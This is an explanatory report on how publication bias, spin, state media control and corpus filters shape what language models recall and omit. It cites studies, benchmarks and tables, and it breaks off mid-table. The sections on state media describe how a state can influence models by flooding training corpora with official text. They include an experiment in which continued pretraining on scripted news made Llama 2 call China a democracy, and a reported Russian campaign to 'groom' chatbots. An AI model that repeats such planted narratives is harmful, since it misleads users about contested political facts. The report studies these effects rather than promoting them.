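One psychology study came close to an ideal test, because the literature contained a positive finding and no model could have been trained on the new null result. Earlier research had reported that anger makes men look competent and high in status but provokes a backlash against women. The study checked this with 27 experimental designs and 7,665 participants in 23 countries, and the gender biases did not reliably appear. Before the results came out, 119 researchers forecast 24 effects and overestimated the bias.

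In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the same forecasts while the results were still unpublished. Its average forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the researchers. This doesn't show whether GPT-4 predicted the backlash, because the 24 effects covered six traits, such as warmth and dominance, and most of the correlation came from differences between the traits. A forecaster could get those differences right and still be wrong about gender.

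Correlation can also hide the inflated effects that publication bias should produce. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review, reports that a model's predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the results in people, even for studies that were not public when the model was trained. Doubling every prediction would leave that correlation unchanged.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used models as stand-ins for participants in 14 published experiments that a large project had already repeated with new participants. Nine had replicated and five had not. Four models each produced 1,000 simulated responses per experimental set-up, and the researchers checked whether the original effect appeared. If the models had simply absorbed the published findings, they should show the five effects that failed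 to replicate as readily as the nine that replicated.

Mostly they did not, but the results depend heavily on the sampling temperature. The reported scores imply that GPT-4o showed a false effect in one of the three failed experiments that gave usable answers at a temperature of 0.5, and in three of four at a temperature of 1. Mistral 7B did better at a temperature of 1, where it showed one false effect in four failed experiments and five of the seven real effects.

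A model can also reproduce a null result only because its answers don't vary. At low temperatures, the simulated participants often all gave the same answer, which made it impossible to calculate an effect, and the researchers counted these cases as failed replications. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama 3 8B showed no false effects, but it found only one of eight real ones. When answers varied slightly, effects could be exaggerated. Effect sizes are calculated by dividing by the spread of the answers, so a tiny spread produced values as high as 21.6, while nothing in the human data exceeded 2. Exaggerated effects in simulated experiments therefore need not come from the literature.

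Post-training may also cause optimism. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests for a consistent bias by asking models for the probability that a plan will succeed and, separately, that it will fail. Fourteen of 16 models leaned towards success, and only Anthropic's frontier models leaned the other way. Post-training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. If post-training can shift the bias in either direction, a model's optimistic answer about a drug is weak evidence of what was in its pretraining data.

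There is only limited evidence that publication bias carries over into what models recall. None of these tests asks a model how large a treatment's benefit is and compares the answer with both the published and the complete record. Antidepressants would suit such a test because their effect size is 0.41 in the published record and 0.31 in the complete record, so a model's answer could be closer to one or the other.

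### Null results written up as successes

The evidence is better on null results that are published but look like successes, as in the 11 antidepressant articles. Researchers call such reporting spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant.

Their own experiment used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with null main results. An earlier team had rewritten each one without spin and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A", so readers could not rely on what they already knew. In one example, a breast cancer drug did not delay the disease significantly longer than its comparator. The original abstract calls it "at least as effective" and recommends it as an additional option. The neutral version says it was not more effective,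 and adds the death rates and another null result that the original leaves out.

Twenty-two models rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, whereas it had raised those of clinicians and cancer researchers by 0.71. Every model was more susceptible than the experts, including models that were good at detecting spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, identified it correctly 97% of the time.

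So the models could often recognise spin but made little use of this when they judged the treatment. Asking them to check for spin before giving a rating cut the average difference to 1.14 points. On a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions, the difference started at 1.99 points and this prompt helped less. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has published the same comparison for current ones.

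Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for ordinary readers. Three judge models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summaries they read were based on spun abstracts. Yun and colleagues did not have human readers rate the summaries.

Summaries can also exaggerate by dropping qualifications, as when "The drug helped adults under 65 in this trial" becomes "the drug helps adults". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), whose results Chauhan reports, found that model summaries of scientific texts overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden a claim. As in Dejl and colleagues' test of comprehensiveness, the information the models left out was in the prompt.

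### Training on failures

The clearest test of a remedy comes from chemistry. Lee reports that when Toniato and colleagues (2025) included failed reactions in a language model's training, its predictions of reaction outcomes became more accurate. Chemists usually attempt a reaction because background knowledge suggests it might work, so each failure shows a limit of that knowledge. Lee also describes an experiment in which a model learned only from failed attempts, and its success rate on tasks with rare rewards rose by orders of magnitude.

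Both experiments involved narrow tasks, and the records of failure already existed. Neither shows that a chatbot trained on unpublished trials would mention them when someone asks about a drug.

Lee argues that scientists once had good reason to leave failed experiments unpublished, because finding a record of one could take more work than repeating it. Language models can search such records with little effort, so writing them down is now worthwhile. Registered Reports, for which a journal guarantees publication whatever the result, appear to help get null results written up. In a comparison that Lee cites, 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of that difference may reflect which hypotheses researchers choose to submit as Registered Reports.

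Lee warns that adding failed experiments to a corpus could make predictions worse if sound experiments that found nothing are mixed with ones that failed because of bad methods. A second proposed experiment would test this by giving models related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure explained. Lee predicts that models given only successes will forecast worse than models given no added context. This experiment has not been run either, and Lee leaves open how to persuade busy researchers or competing companies to publish their failures.

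### Registries, replications and corrected reviews

Training corpora contain more than journal articles, and this is the best reason to doubt that models simply inherit publication bias. The registry numbers in Fezzi's audit are strong evidence that current models have learned from trial registries or from text that cites them. In Vladika and colleagues' test, GPT-4 mentioned reviews in 390 answers without any prompting. People also write about well-known failures. Psychologists long believed that self-control runs down with use, until a large replication found little support for the idea, and the argument that followed is now part of the literature. The antidepressant comparison has been in print since 2008, so an answer that leaves out the missing trials is leaving out published information.

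But these sources have gaps in the same places. Turner and colleagues list seven trials of vilazodone, an antidepressant approved in 2011. Journals published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones. The list gives registry numbers only for the two published trials. The FDA's review is the main source for the other five.

Statistical correction does not always help either, because a reviewer who has only the published trials may see nothing to correct. A common check is the funnel plot, which charts each trial's effect against its precision and should look lopsided if small trials with weak results are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* applied it to the published trials of the 12 older drugs and found no asymmetry for any of them. Yet using the FDA's data instead lowered the estimated effect of every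 drug, by 10% to 41%.

Even a published correction may not reach a model's answers. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any of the concerns.

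## State-controlled media in the training data

Governments can deliberately keep facts out of the written record, whereas scientists and journals leave null results unpublished without anyone planning it. Suppose the police had broken up a protest by residents of the village that the dam flooded. A state that wanted people to forget the episode would have three ways to shape what reaches a training corpus.

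State control of the media can frighten people into self-censorship, in which they avoid writing about something for fear of punishment, without being ordered to. A reporter who sees a protest at a power plant might write about the plant's turbines instead. Self-censorship leaves no trace in the corpus because no page about the protest was written, and from outside it looks like a lack of interest. Researchers can only infer it by comparison, for example if people who write in the same language from abroad cover such protests and people at home don't.

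Censors delete reports that people have already written, or block them shortly before publication. This can leave a dead link, a copy in an older crawl or a foreign archive, or an error message when someone tries to create a page on a banned subject. A protest described in censored reports may survive in the training data as a fact that few documents mention.

Flooding is when a state publishes so much approved material that other accounts shrink to a tiny share of the text without being removed. It is easy to detect because the same phrases recur on thousands of pages, and anyone with the corpus can count them.

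Deletion and flooding can have nearly the same effect on a model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts about the dam mention the village, the same 5% as in the earlier example. If censors delete 45 of those 50 texts, the share falls to about 0.5%. It falls to about the same level if the state instead adds 9,000 articles about the electricity. If a model mentioned the village as often as either corpus does, a user would need about 450 answers, instead of 45, for a 90% chance of seeing it mentioned. However, a search of the corpus would reveal the added articles but not the deletions.

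### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In an early demonstration, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese internet company Baidu.

Baidu Baike's rules allow for all three kinds of control. Editors must register under their real names, which gives them a reason to censor themselves. Reviewers check every edit before it appears. The site automatically returned an error when the researchers tried to create pages on the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests that the Chinese army crushed, and on Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, editors may cite only government outlets.

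Blocking Chinese Wikipedia also weakened it as an alternative to Baidu Baike. After an earlier block in 2005, even users outside the mainland contributed less, apparently because they had lost readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive as training data.

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on each site. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar company get similar lists. For each word they calculated

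score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words.

They then took groups of words on one subject, subtracted the average Wikipedia score from the average Baidu Baike score, and divided by the spread of the scores. A negative result means that the subject has more negative associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers used two sets of positive and negative words. The first contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, as Communist Party propaganda often does. The second comes from a general dictionary of evaluative words.

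| Subject | Stability and chaos | General evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protests and other collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of these differences follow the official line, but the results for dissidents contradict each other. Yang and Roberts think that Baidu Baike contains too little about them for clear associations to form. Of 18 dissidents, two thirds had more links from other pages on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Baidu Baike is larger. The measure of slant therefore became unreliable where Baidu Baike had the least coverage. The method can't detect a complete absence, because it only compares words that occur in both sets of embeddings.

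The slant carried over to programs built on the embeddings. The researchers trained classifiers on the same 5,000 labelled news headlines and varied only the embeddings. The best classifier was right about 83% of the time with Baidu Baike and 82% with Wikipedia, but classifiers using Baidu Baike rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than those using Wikipedia. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, wished Hong Kong a democracy like Taiwan's. A classifier with Baidu Baike's embeddings marked it as negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human labellers marked it as positive.

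Yang and Roberts could not separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the two sites. Censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what those editors know, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain.

### Official phrases in a modern corpus

The evidence on flooding is now much stronger. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies that trace official Chinese text from the web into the answers of commercial models.

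They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages. A page counted as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of an official article. Even among pairs that barely passed this threshold, two human checkers judged 86% and 95% to contain copied text.

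About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese pages in the corpus. Among pages that name particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, while pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Official text is therefore most concentrated in pages on subjects whose coverage the state cares most about. The overall share of 1.64% is about 41 times the share of pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, which is a fairer comparison, the official share was 12 times as large.

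Blocking state websites would not remove most of this text, because only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Removing duplicates would not help much either. CulturaX's developers had already removed them, but most of the matching pages share only some passages with an official article, so they are not duplicates.

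Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for signs of official text in their models' output. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that are typical of the official articles and gave the first half of each to three GPT and two Claude models. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. That was at least as high as their rate for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Some of those phrases were copyright notices that sites attach to reprinted articles.

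The researchers later repeated this test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found much higher rates. *Memorization Evidence*, their page about the test, explains that the newer models had a different prompt and a higher length limit, which may account for part of the increase.

The models have encoded these phrases, in the sense used earlier, because they can continue the text the phrases come from. The test did not include passages that censors had removed, so it can't show whether models have encoded those too.

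### Adding scripted news to a model

Only the third of the six studies changes the training data and measures the effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose training data had included very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media matched to the scripted articles by topic and date, or ordinary web pages. They gave every version the same English fine-tuning so that it could answer questions, then asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra Chinese text.

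After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripts add to it. The researchers also asked each version, after training on 64,000 documents, whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

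The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in English and other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles have in ordinary pretraining, because the model saw them last, when examples tend to have more influence, and without other material mixed in. The researchers say they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

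The experiment by Waight and colleagues was also limited to flooding, because it added text and removed none. They did not measure the effect of deletion, which would require training one model on a corpus that includes critical reports and another on the same corpus without them.

### The same question in two languages

Researchers can't retrain commercial models, but they can ask them the same question in two languages. This is a form of contrastive prompting, which compares a model's answers to the same question under two conditions that differ in one respect. A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if official text has influenced it, its Chinese answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government.

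In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China. One answer in each pair was originally in Chinese, but the researchers translated the answers so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants did not know which one it was. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 is not simply more positive in Chinese.

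When language models judged answers to a larger set of questions, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. For Claude 3, the figures were 68.8% for Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Opus. Some models' answers in Chinese were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

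The fifth study found the same difference with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers also examined a small sample of Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics. In about half of them, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. Such text can reach readers who don't know that a model wrote it or which language the prompt was in.

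The last study covers 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. For each country, the researchers compared answers in that language with answers in English, using about 134 questions on the country's leaders and institutions. The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest media, the two Claude models showed almost no difference, and the GPT models were sometimes harsher in the national language.

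The pattern largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, which is further evidence against a general tendency for models to be positive in some languages.

All the commercial models in the paper are from 2024 or earlier, but the effect persists in newer ones despite several years of safety work. The researchers have since repeated the comparisons on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with media freedom also persists.

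A model whose answers differ little between languages can still be biased. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the answer more favourable to China in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised the political system in official terms. The researchers also compared models in the same language, as described in *Cross-Model Audit*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Official text on the web may not be the cause, since the developers may have trained the model directly to favour China, as Chinese companies do with refusals and omissions.

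These newer results exclude every question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the Chinese–English comparison, that removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the comparison across countries, the share ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The exclusion is justified because a refusal usually loses to a real answer and would distort the score, but it also removes the most visible omissions from the data.

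### Where other sources are scarce

Chinese is one of the most widely written languages on the web. Official text could have much more influence in a language with few other sources, and a dataset from October 2026 shows how few other sources some languages have. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) built it for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* by extracting 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. They count as state media any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and label each outlet as independent or controlled.

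| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

State-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. Some of these outlets may not be Chinese, because the labels don't show which government controls an outlet. Since a reclassification in 2025, they have also included American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia.

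Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2% for Chinese by counting pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues found 1.64% by looking for official wording anywhere. Twelve percent of that 1.64% was on known government and news sites, which also comes to about 0.2%. The corpora and lists of sites differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting outlets misses most of the official text in a language where other sites copy it freely.

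In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump occurred because independent publishers began blocking web crawlers in late 2024. Their page count fell several-fold, while that of controlled outlets changed far less. Between 2013 and 2025, state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. These figures imply that independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%, while controlled ones rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

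Private newspapers also contribute to gaps in the corpus, without any censorship. A memo by FDD (2026), an American think tank, argues that chatbots often link to state media because it is free to read, while most major Western outlets charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers.

Li and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on what state media leave out. They extracted individual facts from Russian and Ukrainian state outlets and grouped them by topic. In English, more than 1,100 of 1,476 topics contained only facts from Russian outlets, partly because those outlets had published about 50 times as many articles. The comparison is fairer in the outlets' own languages, where each side supplied about 430,000 facts. In that data, Russian outlets supplied 96% of the facts about Russia's bridge to Crimea, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, the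 representative body of the Crimean Tatars. A model trained mostly on one side's outlets would learn much less about one of these subjects, even if every article it saw were accurate.

### Data voids and Russian websites

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. The network is a group of sites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was "grooming" language models by filling the web with falsehoods for them to pick up.

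In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation, data voids. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those citations came with a warning that the claim was unverified or linked to disinformation.

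All 34 citations came in response to ten narrow questions about details that mainstream media had hardly covered. Three broader questions about claims that the media had widely debunked produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that information gaps, not deliberate manipulation, explain most of the citations.

Their results support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Mass publishing has the most effect where there is little other text, so one would expect chatbots to cite the Pravda sites on obscure topics whether or not anyone intended to influence them. The researchers reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche topics, while the Pravda sites republish everything. But indiscriminate publishing would also fill the voids, with little extra effort. The sample is too small to settle the question of intent, and the researchers call their results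 preliminary.

The chatbots in this test could search the web, so the answers are better evidence about search results than about training data. The same gap can affect both. If local reporters are too frightened to cover a protest, there is little about it for a model to learn in training or for a search engine to find.

Search also does not automatically correct a one-sided corpus. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country various disputed territories belong to, and supplied passages from state media as context. These passages lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2. Passages from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8, as expected when Wikipedia is also the source of the reference answers.

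### From favourable answers to missing facts

In a commentary on their paper, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that when a country forbids its media to criticise the government, the training data may contain less criticism too. That is plausible, but they did not count what answers leave out in any of their six studies.

The judges in most of these comparisons decided which answer "reflects more positively" on a country or leader. An answer can win by leaving out a massacre, but also by adding praise, choosing milder words or giving a different verdict on the same facts. An account of the dam that applauds the engineers and names the flooded village could beat one that does neither. Omissions are even harder to see because all 828 questions for the language-model judges ask for an opinion or a verdict, such as whether a leader is a dictator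 or an institution is corrupt. A short reply to such a question has little room to describe events.

The difference between languages also has several possible causes. People may write more warmly about their own country without state pressure, and the ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment made answers more favourable. A model might treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the reader is Chinese and adjust its tone. English is not a neutral standard either, since English-language media may be unusually critical of China. The results on media freedom make state control the more likely explanation, but countries with free media also differ from others in wealth and in how much people write online.

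Even without censorship, models can give different answers in different languages. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues compared answers about the vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries and found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way. They accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

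The evidence for flooding is good, because the official text is in the corpora, models have memorised some of it, and adding more changes what a model writes. As for deletion, the missing pages on Baidu Baike show a gap in one source, but a model that also learns from English text may still know about the events. None of these studies has direct evidence of self-censorship, and a corpus search could not provide it.

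A better test would combine the comparison of languages with a checklist of facts. Researchers could choose events that the Chinese state suppresses, list what reliable sources report about each, ask open questions in both languages, and count the listed facts in each answer. They would also need ordinary events as a control, because models may give less complete answers in one language on any topic. If the English answer included the deaths of protesters and the Chinese one did not, the model would have learned the fact but omitted it in Chinese, perhaps without any developer intending it. If neither answer included the deaths, the researchers could give the model the opening of an article about the protest and see whether its continuation mentioned them. The test would still miss a protest that every witness was too frightened to write about.

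## Rare facts and the account that fewer sources report

Most facts appear in only a few documents, and censorship is usually not the reason. The local newspapers named the flooded village because their readers lived nearby, and the national papers had no reason to. Badhe and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of such long-tail knowledge. Their survey covers small languages and dialects, places with little presence online, specialist subjects, and facts that are very new or so old that archives digitised them late. In one test they describe, models ranked American holidays accurately but did substantially worse on events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

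A subject can become underwritten twice. Few people write about it, and then developers' filters discard part of what they wrote.

### Filters and blocklists

The makers of C4, a web corpus that several later corpora include, removed every page containing any word on a blocklist originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

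The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English, and 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English. If a community wrote 1% of all pages and lost 42% of them, while everyone else lost 6.2%, its share would fall to 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.938 × 99), or about 0.62%. The filter makes the shortage worse, but most of it existed before filtering.

African American English is rare in other corpora too. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open corpora for this variety, which it calls African American Language. The variety made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.07% in C4 and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The figure was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection of educational pages used as a baseline. The study also ran 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 were more likely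 to remove this variety than mainstream English.

These percentages are rough. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts that the classifier picked out and found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares are probably lower, unless the classifier also missed many texts. Deas and colleagues think that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation than tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

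Removing pages written in a dialect does not necessarily remove a topic, and neither study counted the facts lost with those pages. Some were probably lost, because people often write about their own neighbourhood in their own variety of English. The blocklist also did some good, since annotators judged more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the version of C4 without it.

Quality filters, like bad-word filters, can remove rare knowledge. Some developers train a classifier to prefer pages that resemble a chosen collection of text. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Simple rules can also remove useful pages. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a new corpus, reports that a rule against pages with too few letters, used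 to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of formulas. The corpus's developers dropped five such rules and lowered the minimum page length from 50 words to 25 to keep short pages that contain useful facts. Their rules kept 87.3% of the documents.

Other developers discard far more. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied an imitation of one well-known set of filters to a small pool of web text and kept 13% of it. The paper concludes that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, which suggests that developers could discard less.

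Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran C4's blocklist and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than those mentioning cisgender people, because it lacks the relevant vocabulary.

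Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both were students and Stranisci and colleagues deliberately gave them many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, a person will often keep a sentence that an automated filter rejects, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which a toxicity classifier flagged.

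All these audits measure text that developers discard as a side effect of cleaning, rather than dangerous material they remove on purpose. None tests whether the resulting models omit anything from their answers.

### A test made from discarded pages

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) starts from the discarded pages and tests models' answers. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, uses facts on which sources disagree. Suppose most reports say the reservoir displaced 300 people and two local papers say 450. The benchmark would ask how many people were displaced and check whether the answer gives both figures.

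The researchers ran a standard quality classifier over an open web corpus and kept the pages that scored too low for ordinary training. Comparing every pair of pages would have taken too much computation, so they compared only pages that covered the same narrow subject or named the same person, place or event. They then used a language model to classify whether the two pages in each pair agreed on a specific fact, contradicted each other, or did neither.

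Another model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 contradictions. Half of the questions name their subject, and the rest describe it with clues, such as "the Albanian-born Roman Catholic nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity". A model with web access then searched for reliable sources for each account that were independent of the original pages, and human reviewers checked what it found. They kept 1,094 questions, based on 402 separate disagreements.

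The test is closed-book, and its instructions explicitly call for every value the model can recall if reputable sources differ, one value if it can recall only one, and an admission if it can recall none. Ordinary questions don't include this request, so omissions are probably more common in everyday use.

A judge model sorts each answer into one of three groups:

- **Complete recall (C):** the answer gives every verified account and no wrong one.
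- **Partial recall (P):** it gives at least one verified account but not all of them, and no wrong one.
- **Failed recall (F):** it gives no verified account, or it endorses a wrong one.

The shares C, P and F add up to 100%. Conditional completeness is the share of complete answers among those that recall something correct:

K = C / (C + P).

Kimi-K3, the best model in the test, gave both accounts on 573 questions, only one on 495, and failed on 26. Its K is 573 / (573 + 495), or 53.65%. Human annotators who checked answers from four leading models agreed with the judge 90% to 93% of the time, and the judge rated recall as complete slightly more often than they did.

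### What 32 models recalled

The table gives the results for nine of the 32 models, in percent.

| Model | Complete (C) | Partial (P) | Failed (F) | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 52.38 | 45.25 | 2.38 | 53.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.37 | 47.44 | 2.19 | 51.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18 | 47.17 | 2.65 | 51.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.15 | 50.46 | 5.39 | 46.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.99 | 64.08 | 3.93 | 33.30 |
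| Qwen3.5, 397B | 32.27 | 59.23 | 8.50 | 35.26 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 21.02 | 55.94 | 23.03 | 27.32 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 12.25 | 46.25 | 41.50 | 20.94 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 1.65 | 17.00 | 81.35 | 8.82 |

On a test that accepts any verified answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score 96% and Kimi-K3 98%. But DeepSeek gave both accounts on only a third of the questions, while Kimi did so on more than half.

Larger models fail much less often, but most of the improvement comes from answers that give only one account. Between the 2-billion and 397-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, failures fell by about 73 percentage points, while partial recall rose by 42 points and complete recall by 31. Among answers that recalled something correct, the share that were complete (K) rose from 9% to 35%, so the largest version still left out an account in nearly two thirds of such answers.

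Letting a model reason before it answers raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters gained between 0.7 and 4.4 points. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models lost 0.64 and 0.37 points, a net loss of seven and four questions respectively, which could be chance.

In individual answers, reasoning can lead a model to omit the less common account. When asked for Frederick Douglass's birth year, the smallest Qwen3.5 model without reasoning gave 1818 and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it called 1818 the generally accepted year and mentioned unspecified "variations", but left out 1817.

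The models often omit different accounts. Taking the best answer to each question from all 32 models raises complete recall to 81.2%. Some of that increase is luck, because 32 attempts have more chances to succeed than one, but it also means that other models could state many of the accounts that Kimi-K3 left out. On the other 206 questions, no model gave both accounts. One of these questions asks how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, which sources report as 78 or 80.

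Results also depend on the subject. The average model gave both accounts on 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, but on only 6.2% of those about consumer products. Nearly all models gave more than one estimate of the death toll of the 1918 influenza, but none gave both reported dollar prices of a cheap phone, the Freedom 251. Historians discuss the range of estimates for the pandemic, so a model can learn more than one from a single text, whereas few people would write an article about the disagreement over the phone's price.

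### Document counts and completeness

To see whether coverage explains these omissions, the researchers counted how many documents in their corpus supported each account, leaving out the pages they had used to write the question. They took logarithms, because a few accounts have very many documents, and expressed each count in standard deviations from the average. They then fitted this equation to the questions:

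Y = α + β₁ × (majority count) + β₂ × (minority count) + error.

Y is the share of models with complete recall on a question. Each β estimates how much that share changes when one count rises by a standard deviation and the other stays the same. The researchers repeated the calculation for partial and failed recall. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Complete | Partial | Failed |
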